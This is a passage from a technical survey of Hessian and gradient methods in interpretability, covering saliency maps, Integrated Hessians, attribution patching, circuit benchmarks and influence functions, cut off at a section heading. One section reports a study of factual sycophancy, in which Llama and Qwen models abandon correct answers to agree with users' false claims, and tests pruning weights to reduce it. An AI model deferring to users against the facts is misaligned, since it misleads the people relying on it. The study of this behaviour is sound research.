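Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, studied what the Hessian adds to the plain gradient. They define a saliency map as the change Δ to the input that maximizes the predicted increase in loss, minus a penalty on the size of Δ:

g·Δ + ½·Δ·H·Δ − λ‖Δ‖²

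Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Without the Hessian term, the best Δ is g/(2λ), which is the gradient map rescaled. With it, the best Δ is (2λI − H)⁻¹g. Displaying a map removes its scale, so the two maps look the same if they point in the same direction.

A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In a ReLU network, every logit is a linear function of the input within a small region, so all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax and the loss function. Let p be the list of class probabilities, y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and W a matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits. Then

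g = W(p − y)

H = W(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)Wᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which here equals the Hessian exactly because the logits have no second derivatives. For the same reason, a map that explains a logit instead of the loss has no second-order term at all. The Hessian for an ImageNet photograph has about 23 billion entries, but the formula reduces the search for its eigenvectors to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. For ResNet-50 the whole calculation took about 4.2 seconds.

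Singla and colleagues then consider a confident prediction among c classes. The correct class has probability 1 − (c − 1)ε, and every other class has the same tiny probability ε. Ignoring terms in ε², the matrix diag(p) − p·pᵀ has one eigenvalue of cε, c − 2 eigenvalues of ε and one of zero. With 1,000 classes, the largest is 1,000 times each of the others. Its eigenvector is (1 − c, 1, …, 1), which is proportional to p − y, and multiplying p − y by W gives the gradient. Keeping only this eigenvalue leaves

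H ≈ g·gᵀ/(ε(c − 1))

This matrix has rank one, and multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of g. The Hessian can therefore change the map's length but not its direction.

The proof relies on spreading the remaining probability evenly over all the other classes, whereas a real classifier may divide most of it among a few similar ones. With only two classes, the result still holds and is stronger, because the formulas give a Hessian that is exactly rank one, with its leading eigenvector parallel to the gradient, at any level of confidence. This partly settles the case of few classes, which Singla and colleagues list as an open problem.

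With two rival classes, the result can fail. Suppose that class 1 is correct and its logit is constant. Raising input 1 by one unit lowers the logit of class 2 by 3, and raising input 2 by one unit lowers the logit of class 3 by 2. If the class probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the gradient is (−0.6, −0.6), so a first-order map gives the inputs equal importance. The Hessian has diagonal entries of 1.44 and 0.84 and off-diagonal entries of −0.36. With λ = 1, the second-order map is (−0.92, −0.23), which makes input 1 four times as important as input 2. The difference remains at high confidence. If the probability of class 1 rises to 99.8 per cent, with the remainder divided in the same ratio and λ reduced in proportion to the Hessian, input 1 still scores more than twice as high as input 2.

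### When the Hessian changes the map

Singla and colleagues compared the two maps for 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50. Once rescaled to the same length, the maps were nearly identical for confident predictions but often very different for uncertain ones. They found a similar trend in SE-ResNet-50, whose logits are not piecewise linear because the network contains sigmoid functions. In simulations with random linear models, where the remaining probability was divided evenly among the other classes, the rank-one approximation quickly became accurate as the number of classes or the confidence increased.

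The two maps may agree on confident photographs for a simpler reason than the rank-one structure. Singla and colleagues set λ to half the Hessian's largest eigenvalue plus 10. As confidence approaches 100 per cent, the Hessian shrinks towards zero and the constant dominates, so the maps converge whatever the Hessian's structure. In the three-class example at 50 per cent confidence, this rule gives λ = 10.8 and reduces input 1's advantage from a factor of 4 to 1.03. They report that the constant had little effect on the maps once it exceeded a threshold, but a more direct test would compare the gradient with the Hessian's leading eigenvector in the trained network.

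The Hessian therefore matters most when a network is undecided between a few classes. Singla and colleagues conjecture that second-order maps are more faithful in such cases, but they judged the maps by eye. Ablation could test the conjecture by removing each map's highest-ranked pixels and comparing the effects on the prediction.

The same question arises for language models because they choose each token from many thousands of possibilities. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that first-order gradients miss non-linear sensitivity. Its method combines a second-order term with measures of causal flow between tokens and of the information that a token provides about the output. Better results from the combination would show that the Hessian helped only if removing the second-order term alone made them worse.

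The near-rank-one argument does not directly apply to these models. Their logits are not piecewise linear, so the Hessian has a second part, in addition to the Gauss-Newton part, that contains the logits' second derivatives. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) treats this second part as negligible for confident predictions, since it shrinks as the probability of the chosen class approaches 1. But the Gauss-Newton part shrinks at the same rate, so confidence alone does not make the second part small relative to it.

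### Interactions between inputs

A map with one score per input cannot show that two inputs matter only in combination. For example, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½ for both f = x_1·x_2 and f = (x_1 + x_2)/2. Yet in the product, neither input has any effect while the other is zero.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, distinguish such cases with a method called Integrated Hessians. The integrated-gradients score of input i is itself a function of all the inputs, so they apply integrated gradients to it again to find how much input j contributed to that score. For two different inputs, the result is

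Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j)·∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

The full table of Γ values, including a diagonal entry for each input, again sums to f(x) − f(x′). For the average, the interaction is zero and each diagonal entry is ½. For the product, all four entries are ¼. The method detects the interaction, but it also assigns each input a "main effect" of ¼, which is hard to reconcile with neither input having any effect alone.

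Integrating along a path also avoids the saturation problem for second derivatives. In a network trained on XOR, the ordinary Hessian is zero at all four data points because the output is flat there. The output is the same at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and integrated gradients gives both points the same scores. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction at (1, 1), where the two input features cancel each other's effects.

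Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare how two models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A small convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. Most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

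Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU in a trained network with softplus, a smooth approximation, because the output of a ReLU network has zero second derivatives almost everywhere. They do not retrain the network. A smoother curve makes the integral easier to approximate, but it moves the function further from the one the network learned.

One experiment used simulated data with known interactions. It removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians did better than the ordinary Hessian and two other methods. According to the paper's main text, it also did better than an estimate of the Shapley interaction index on every type of interaction, but a caption lists that estimate as an exception. Computing the Shapley estimate for 1,000 samples with 500 inputs each would have taken about 1,000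 hours. Even Integrated Hessians produces a score for every pair of inputs, so it is better suited to sentences and tables of data than to photographs, which have billions of pairs of pixel values.

### Randomization tests

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

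Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use a network.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After many layers had become random, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar, but the ranking by signed score had lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird whatever the weights are. Singla and colleagues argue against this multiplication because it can create visual artefacts that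 are not in the importance scores.

Later work questioned how informative the tests are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the data. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps of random noise easily score high. The test therefore favours methods with noisy gradients, and its rankings differed considerably from those of tests that cover parts of the image.

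*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map may then change because of the noise, even if it was a poor explanation, so passing the weight test is weak evidence that a map is a good one. Failing the test is still a serious problem for a method meant to help debug a model, provided that the random weights changed the model's output. Integrated Hessians passed both of the original tests, but its results on simulated data with known interactions are better evidence of its accuracy.

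### Input curvature and the stability of maps

If an input changes by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by about H·δ, where H is the input Hessian. When H has a large eigenvalue, a tiny change to an image can therefore alter the saliency map drastically while leaving the prediction the same. The Hessian is useful even when it is left out of the map, because it measures how far a first-order map can be trusted.

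Mehrpanah and colleagues connect this input curvature to the curvature in the weights. The one-weight network from the first section outputs w·x, so its derivative is x with respect to the weight and w with respect to the input. For half the squared error, the curvature is therefore x² along the weight and w² along the input, or 4 and 2.25 at x = 2 and w = 1.5. In a deep network, the weight curvature gives only an upper limit on the input curvature, and that limit also depends on the sizes of the weights and activations.

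Training with a high learning rate tends to avoid minima with high weight curvature, because the steps overshoot. For the one-weight network, whose curvature is 4, training diverges at any learning rate above 0.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a higher learning rate should therefore also reduce input curvature and make saliency maps more stable. Their proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that the ratio linking the two curvatures does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption on a three-layer digit classifier. Even with these assumptions, the proof seems incomplete, because lowering an upper limit on the curvature does not guarantee that the curvature itself falls.

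The experiments are more persuasive. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then searched for small changes to each image that altered the direction of its gradient map while keeping the network's output nearly constant. Their sensitivity measure ranges from about 0, for a map that does not change, to about 2.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
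|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The high learning rate gave about the same stability and accuracy as the penalty on input gradients, but the penalty made training about four times slower. The comparison somewhat favours the high learning rate, because Mehrpanah and colleagues tuned the other methods at a lower learning rate. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they had to keep a lower learning rate in the final layer to keep training stable.

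Stability alone is not enough. In the last row, replacing ReLU with softplus after training gave ResNet-50 perfectly stable maps but reduced its accuracy to chance. Integrated Hessians relies on the same replacement, so the softplus curve has to stay close enough to ReLU to preserve the network's predictions.

The benefit of a high learning rate did not reliably extend to maps based on attention weights, which record how strongly a transformer draws on each part of its input. Higher learning rates concentrated the attention on fewer image patches, which made it easier for a small change in the image to redirect it. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights do not have to add up to 1, a high learning rate made the attention maps more stable too. This change prevents reusing the weights of existing pretrained transformers, and the team trained all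 its networks from scratch on small image datasets.

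## Gradient estimates of what components and weights do

A saliency map uses derivatives to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Derivatives can also divide it among the parts of a network, such as attention heads, neurons or single weights. The direct test of a part's importance is again ablation, and activation patching is a widely used form of it for language models.

### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

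Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one important detail. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use one prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, and another that names Beijing instead. To test a component, they run the model on the Barcelona prompt but give that component its activation from the Beijing prompt. If "Spain" becomes less likely, the component was carrying information about the city. The component's effect is the change in a loss L, here the negative log-probability of "Spain".

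Setting the activation to zero is a simpler ablation, but the activation may never be zero on real text, so later layers may respond in ways they normally would not. Patching uses a value that the activation does take.

Every component needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component has activation a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the first-order Taylor estimate of its effect is

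(a′ − a)·∂L/∂a

One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass on the first prompt gives all the gradients, so three passes replace 2.7 billion.

If a′ is zero, the estimate becomes −a·∂L/∂a, whose absolute value is the first-order score for pruning channels. Deleting a weight changes it from w to 0, so the same formula gives −w·g, whose absolute value is SNIP's score. The connection is closer than a shared formula. A weight in a linear layer carries the signal w·x_t to an output z_t at each token t, and its gradient g is the sum of x_t·∂L/∂z_t over the tokens. Therefore

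−w·g = Σ_t (0 − w·x_t)·∂L/∂z_t

Deleting a weight sets the signal along one connection to zero at every token, and attribution patching estimates the size of the effect as |g·w|.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can draw on, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first token's score minus the second's.

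Suppose s is 6 on the first prompt, and patching a query changes it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.02. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.10, still about a ninth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the step exactly. They recalculate the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

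The other cause is cancellation. When a neuron's effects through different paths nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can be large relative to the total. Suppose patching a neuron raises the loss by 1 through its direct connection to the output but lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the effect through the later layer by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

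Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 1, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. It greatly improved the estimates for three neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected when direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its error had a different cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled. Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*.

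### Agreement with exact patching

Kramár and colleagues tested these estimates on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They ranked components by estimated effect, patched them in that order to measure their true effects, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest ones. Attribution patching outperformed every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components and inferring individual effects from the results. AtP\* improved on attribution patching. Both methods were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text than when they were carefully matched.

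GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping the softmax correction for attention components and using plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers, since a larger change is more likely to have non-linear effects.

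The tests show that gradients can produce a good shortlist. Exact patching of the shortlist then reveals any component that was ranked too high, but misses those ranked too low to be included. Kramár and colleagues check for such omissions by patching random subsets of the remaining components and using the results to put an upper limit on any effect they missed.

They did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the test error on GPT-2. If errors are usually this concentrated, patching a few components exactly could correct most of the error, provided researchers can identify which ones to patch.

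### Edge attribution and integrated gradients

One component's output usually feeds many later components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each of these connections, or edges, separately. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

EAP-IG improves the estimate with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the attention example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps from 6 to −2 predicts a drop of 0.89, almost exactly the true value. One version moves the input embeddings from one prompt towards the other and needs a few times as many passes as EAP. Another moves each layer's activations in turn, so its computation also grows with the number of layers.

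Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested how well such scores identify a circuit, a set of components and edges that performs a task. They keep the highest-scoring edges and replace the signals on all the others with their values from the contrasting prompt. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to the contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is

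f = (m_circuit − m_none)/(m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the value with every edge patched. A circuit that fully preserves the model's preference has f = 1. The benchmark's main error measure averages |1 − f| over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them.

The table gives this error for selected models and tasks. In the names task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

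| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | not tested |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
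| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Information flow routes, a simpler method that uses no gradients or patching, keeps an edge if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input. It did worse than random scores in three of the 11 combinations of model and task, so the gradient contributes a lot. Scoring whole components also did poorly, probably because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

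The learned mask method trains a number for each edge to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. Unlike the other methods, it evaluates many edges together. It matched EAP-IG on GPT-2 but not on the multiple-choice task, and it used too much memory for the larger models.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs performs best overall. On the error measure, this depends on a single result, the names task on Qwen. EAP-IG's average error over all 11 combinations is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP, but without that result EAP-IG averages 0.073 and EAP 0.068. The case for EAP-IG is stronger on the benchmark's other measure, the average of f itself, where it beats EAP in all 11 combinations. That measure rewards finding components that help with the task. On Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits for the names task had an average f of 3.20, so they favoured the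 correct answer far more strongly than the full model did. They were not faithful copies of the model, because they left out components that work against the correct answer.

Exact patching did much worse than EAP on Qwen, even though EAP's gradients are meant to approximate it. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, or because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither explanation seems sufficient for their test on a model trained to contain a known circuit. Exact patching scored 0.28 at telling the circuit's edges from the others and EAP scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Noise alone should give a score around 0.5.

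*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of three teams that tried to improve on these methods. One team, Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On GPT-2's names task, this raised the average f from 1.85 (EAP-IG on inputs) to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching, but it barely changed the error measure.

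Nikankin and colleagues recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores changed sign, and changed how the final edges are chosen. Their method's error was 0.01 lower than that of EAP-IG on inputs in three of nine cases, the same in three and higher in three. For Llama on the multiple-choice task, their method had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. On the names task, this worked well for GPT-2, with an error of 0.02, but not for Qwen, with an error of 0.57.

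*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the benchmark to test RelP, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model instead of averaging them along a path. The paper reports that RelP works well for edges between large modules as well as for finer features.

### Pruning weights that support sycophancy

Because −w·g estimates how deleting a weight changes any chosen loss, it can also help find the weights behind one behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used it in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* to study factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes a false one. They asked whether this relies on the same weights as useful updating, such as accepting a correction from a textbook.

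Their method gives each weight two scores. The pruning score is the average of −w·∂ℓ/∂w over many sycophantic answers, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the answer. A high pruning score predicts that deleting the weight will make sycophantic answers less likely. The preservation score is the average of |w·∂ℓ/∂w| over ordinary answers that the model should keep giving.

Suppose a weight of 0.4 has gradients of −0.5 and −0.3 on two sycophantic answers. Its pruning score is the average of 0.2 and 0.12, or 0.16. If its gradients on two ordinary answers are 0.2 and −0.2, its preservation score is 0.08, because that score averages absolute values and the opposite signs don't cancel. Averaging signed gradients discards useful information in ordinary pruning, but the pruning score here keeps the sign because a weight that encourages some sycophantic answers and discourages others is a poor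 target.

The pruning score can still suffer from saturation. When a model is almost certain of its sycophantic answer, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the examples where the model is most confident in that answer contribute least to the score.

Shapira and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took multiple-choice questions from two datasets that both models answered correctly, then added a user's statement that either endorsed a wrong option or cast doubt on the right one. They kept the cases in which the model gave in to the user. Each model's pruning set had 512 examples, balanced across datasets, kinds of statement, and single-message and follow-up formats. The preservation set had 256 neutral factual questions and 256 general instructions. Neither set contained claims from experts, textbooks or other outside sources.

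In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005 per cent of weights with the highest preservation scores. They converted the pruning scores of the rest to percentile ranks within the matrix, because the raw scores differ in scale between matrices. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the model, about one in ten million, to zero.

As a control, they deleted 1,000 random weights with a similar distribution of magnitudes from the same matrices. They also tried two system prompts that discourage agreeing with the user too readily, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The table shows the percentage of new questions from the same datasets on which each model gave in to the user.

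| Model and user's approach | Original | Targeted pruning | Random pruning | Mild prompt | Firm prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same wording as pruning set | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama, pushback after an answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama, argument for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen, same wording as pruning set | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 |
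| Qwen, pushback after an answer | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen, argument for a wrong answer | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 66.4 |

The random control resembles the test in which Frankle and colleagues shuffled pruning masks within layers. Shuffling masks chosen before training did not hurt performance, but here the result depends on which individual weights are chosen. The score must therefore contain information beyond a weight's size and location. The study did not compare this score with other ways of choosing weights, such as Wanda's score or one based on the Hessian, so it does not show that this one is better.

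Targeted pruning did little damage to other abilities. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 57.0 to 57.7 per cent. Qwen's fell from 67.9 to 64.3 per cent, compared with 67.5 after random pruning. The mild prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy more than pruning did in two of the three tests above, but it lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy to 35.9 per cent.

Pruning also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported. The correct claims came after wrong initial answers, so moving towards them is useful.

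| Model and claim | User, original | User, pruned | Reliable source, original | Reliable source, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct claim | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama, false claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen, correct claim | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen, false claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a reliable source's correct claims by 53 per cent, but reduced the influence of a user's false claims by only 35 per cent. The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not simply become worse at using context. Pruning did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work.

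Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights chosen for each model, 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 85 and 70 per cent, while weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by 1 per cent or less.

The factual-recall control is weaker than it looks because it used open-ended questions, whereas the user claims and source claims came with multiple-choice questions. Some of the shared weights may help the model choose or change an option letter. The preservation set included neutral multiple-choice questions, which should have protected some of these weights, but selecting the control weights using such questions would be a better test.

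It is also unclear whether pruning could reduce sycophancy without reducing useful updating. The preservation set contained no examples of useful updating, so the selection did not account for it. Shapira and colleagues think separating the two will probably require further training. A simple first test would be to add corrections from reliable sources to the preservation set.

### Weights that act together

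Shapira and colleagues scored each weight separately but deleted 1,000 weights at once. Adding up the first-order scores leaves out the second-order terms, which contain each deleted weight's own curvature and the interactions between deleted weights. As in the two-weight networks of the first section, interactions can make such a sum too low or too high.

Shapira and colleagues explain that whether deleting so few weights makes these terms negligible depends on where the curvature lies. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and none along any other. If that direction is spread evenly over a million weights, the curvature along a change confined to 1,000 of them is at most 0.1. If the direction lies along a single weight that is among those deleted, the curvature along the change can be as high as 100.

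They do not estimate the second-order terms for their models, so the size of the interactions is unknown. This does not undermine their main finding, because they measured sycophancy after actually deleting the weights. But the selection may have missed weights that matter only in combination, so the measured overlap between sycophancy and useful updating may differ from the true overlap. Individual weights may also be the wrong unit for this question. Merullo and colleagues instead divide weight matrices into components ordered by curvature.

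### Hessian measures for locating faults

Jahan and Rahman (2025), in *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, argue that the Hessian locates the source of training faults better than gradients do. They studied a document classifier called HAN, a video classifier and DistilBERT. They simulated faults by adding random noise to the attention weights during training and observed how the loss changed.

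They estimated the trace of each attention layer's Hessian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. In each model, the layer with a negative trace was the one whose loss responded most to noise. The table also gives the largest eigenvalue by magnitude among those they list.

| Model | Attention layer | Trace | Eigenvalue of greatest magnitude | Most sensitive to noise |
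|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | Word | −5.72 | 0.449 | yes |
| HAN | Sentence | 2.86 | 0.039 | no |
| Video classifier | Spatial | 1.92 | 0.023 | no |
| Video classifier | Temporal | 4.37 | 0.058 | no |
| Video classifier | Cross-attention | −2.11 | −0.202 | yes |
| DistilBERT | Query | −2.24 | −0.147 | yes |
| DistilBERT | Key | 3.12 | 0.048 | no |
| DistilBERT | Output | 1.75 | 0.048 | no |

All three layers with negative traces have some positive eigenvalues, so the loss is not concave in them, although Jahan and Rahman describe these layers as concave. In HAN's word attention, the largest positive eigenvalue (0.449) is slightly larger in magnitude than the most negative one (−0.419).

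The sign of the trace is also a doubtful measure of fragility. If the noise in each weight is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation α, the first-order change in loss averages to zero, and the second-order change averages

½·α²·Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the trace. For word attention and α = 0.1, this is −0.029, so the noise should slightly lower the loss on average. The size of the trace does not explain the results either, since temporal attention has a trace about twice as large as cross-attention's but was less sensitive. The eigenvalues fit better. In every model, the most sensitive layer has the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude, though eight layers in three models are too few to establish a rule.

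Jahan and Rahman also examined off-diagonal Hessian entries in HAN. The entry linking a word-attention parameter, W₂, to a sentence-attention parameter was −0.68, which they interpreted as a strong correlation that lets faults spread. But a Hessian entry depends on the scale of the parameters, so it is not a correlation, and judging how strong the interaction is requires the corresponding diagonal entries.

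Adding noise to W₂ and another word-attention parameter raised the share of inconsistent predictions from 5 to 30 per cent. Lowering the learning rate for these two parameters reduced that share to 10 per cent and changed the off-diagonal entry to −0.41. The intervention helped, but a lower learning rate can steady training whether or not the Hessian identified the right cause.

They report only one gradient measurement, a norm of about 1.25 for W₂, which they describe as a sign of large updates. The gradient had therefore already pointed to one of the parameters they later stabilized. Since they chose where to add the noise, they could have ranked the layers by gradient norm and by each Hessian measure, then counted how often each ranking put the noisy layer first. Without that comparison, their results do not support the claim that the Hessian locates faults better than the gradient does.

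## Influence functions and training data

We can also explain a model's behaviour by finding the training examples that caused it. The direct test is again ablation, which here means removing an example, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Testing every example this way would take one training run per example. An influence function estimates the results from a single trained model. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

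### Reweighting one example

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give the standard derivation. Let θ be the list of all the weights and J(θ) the average loss over N training examples. Now give example m a little extra importance, ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + (ε/N)·L_m(θ)

where L_m is the loss on example m. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1 removes the example. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

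∇J(θ) + (ε/N)·∇L_m(θ) = 0

As ε changes, the minimum moves, but this gradient has to stay zero. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 therefore gives

H·(dθ/dε) + g_m/N = 0

where H is the Hessian of the average loss and g_m is the gradient of the loss on example m. Solving for dθ/dε gives −H⁻¹g_m/N. Removing the example changes ε by −1, so the weights move by about H⁻¹g_m/N. To find the effect on a test example q, we multiply this movement by the gradient of the test loss, g_q:

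ΔL_q ≈ (1/N)·g_q·H⁻¹·g_m

The influence score is g_q·H⁻¹·g_m. A positive score predicts that removing the training example would raise the test loss, so the example was helpful. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the inverse Hessian in much the same way, to calculate how to adjust the other weights after one is deleted.

### A regression with one weight

Suppose a model outputs w·x and has three training examples (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4). With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is w = 2 and the Hessian is the average of x², which is also 2. The test example has x = 3 and the correct output 5. The model outputs 6, so the test loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 3. For each training example, the table compares the influence estimate with the result of retraining on the other two.

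| Removed example | Its gradient | Estimated w | Retrained w | Estimated test loss | Retrained test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The estimates have the right signs but are slightly inaccurate. The formula keeps the Hessian fixed, although removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. It also treats the test loss as linear. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. If the training set contained a hundred copies of each example, removing one copy of (1, 3) would lower w by 1/599, and the formula would estimate 1/600.

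With only one weight, the inverse Hessian multiplies every score by the same number, so the product g_q·g_m gives the same ranking. With more weights, the rankings can differ. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Training examples with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 2) have dot products of 10 and 2 with the test gradient, but influence scores of 0.1 and 2, which reverses their order. The high curvature means that the rest of the data strongly constrains the first weight, so removing one example barely changes it.

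### Damping and EK-FAC

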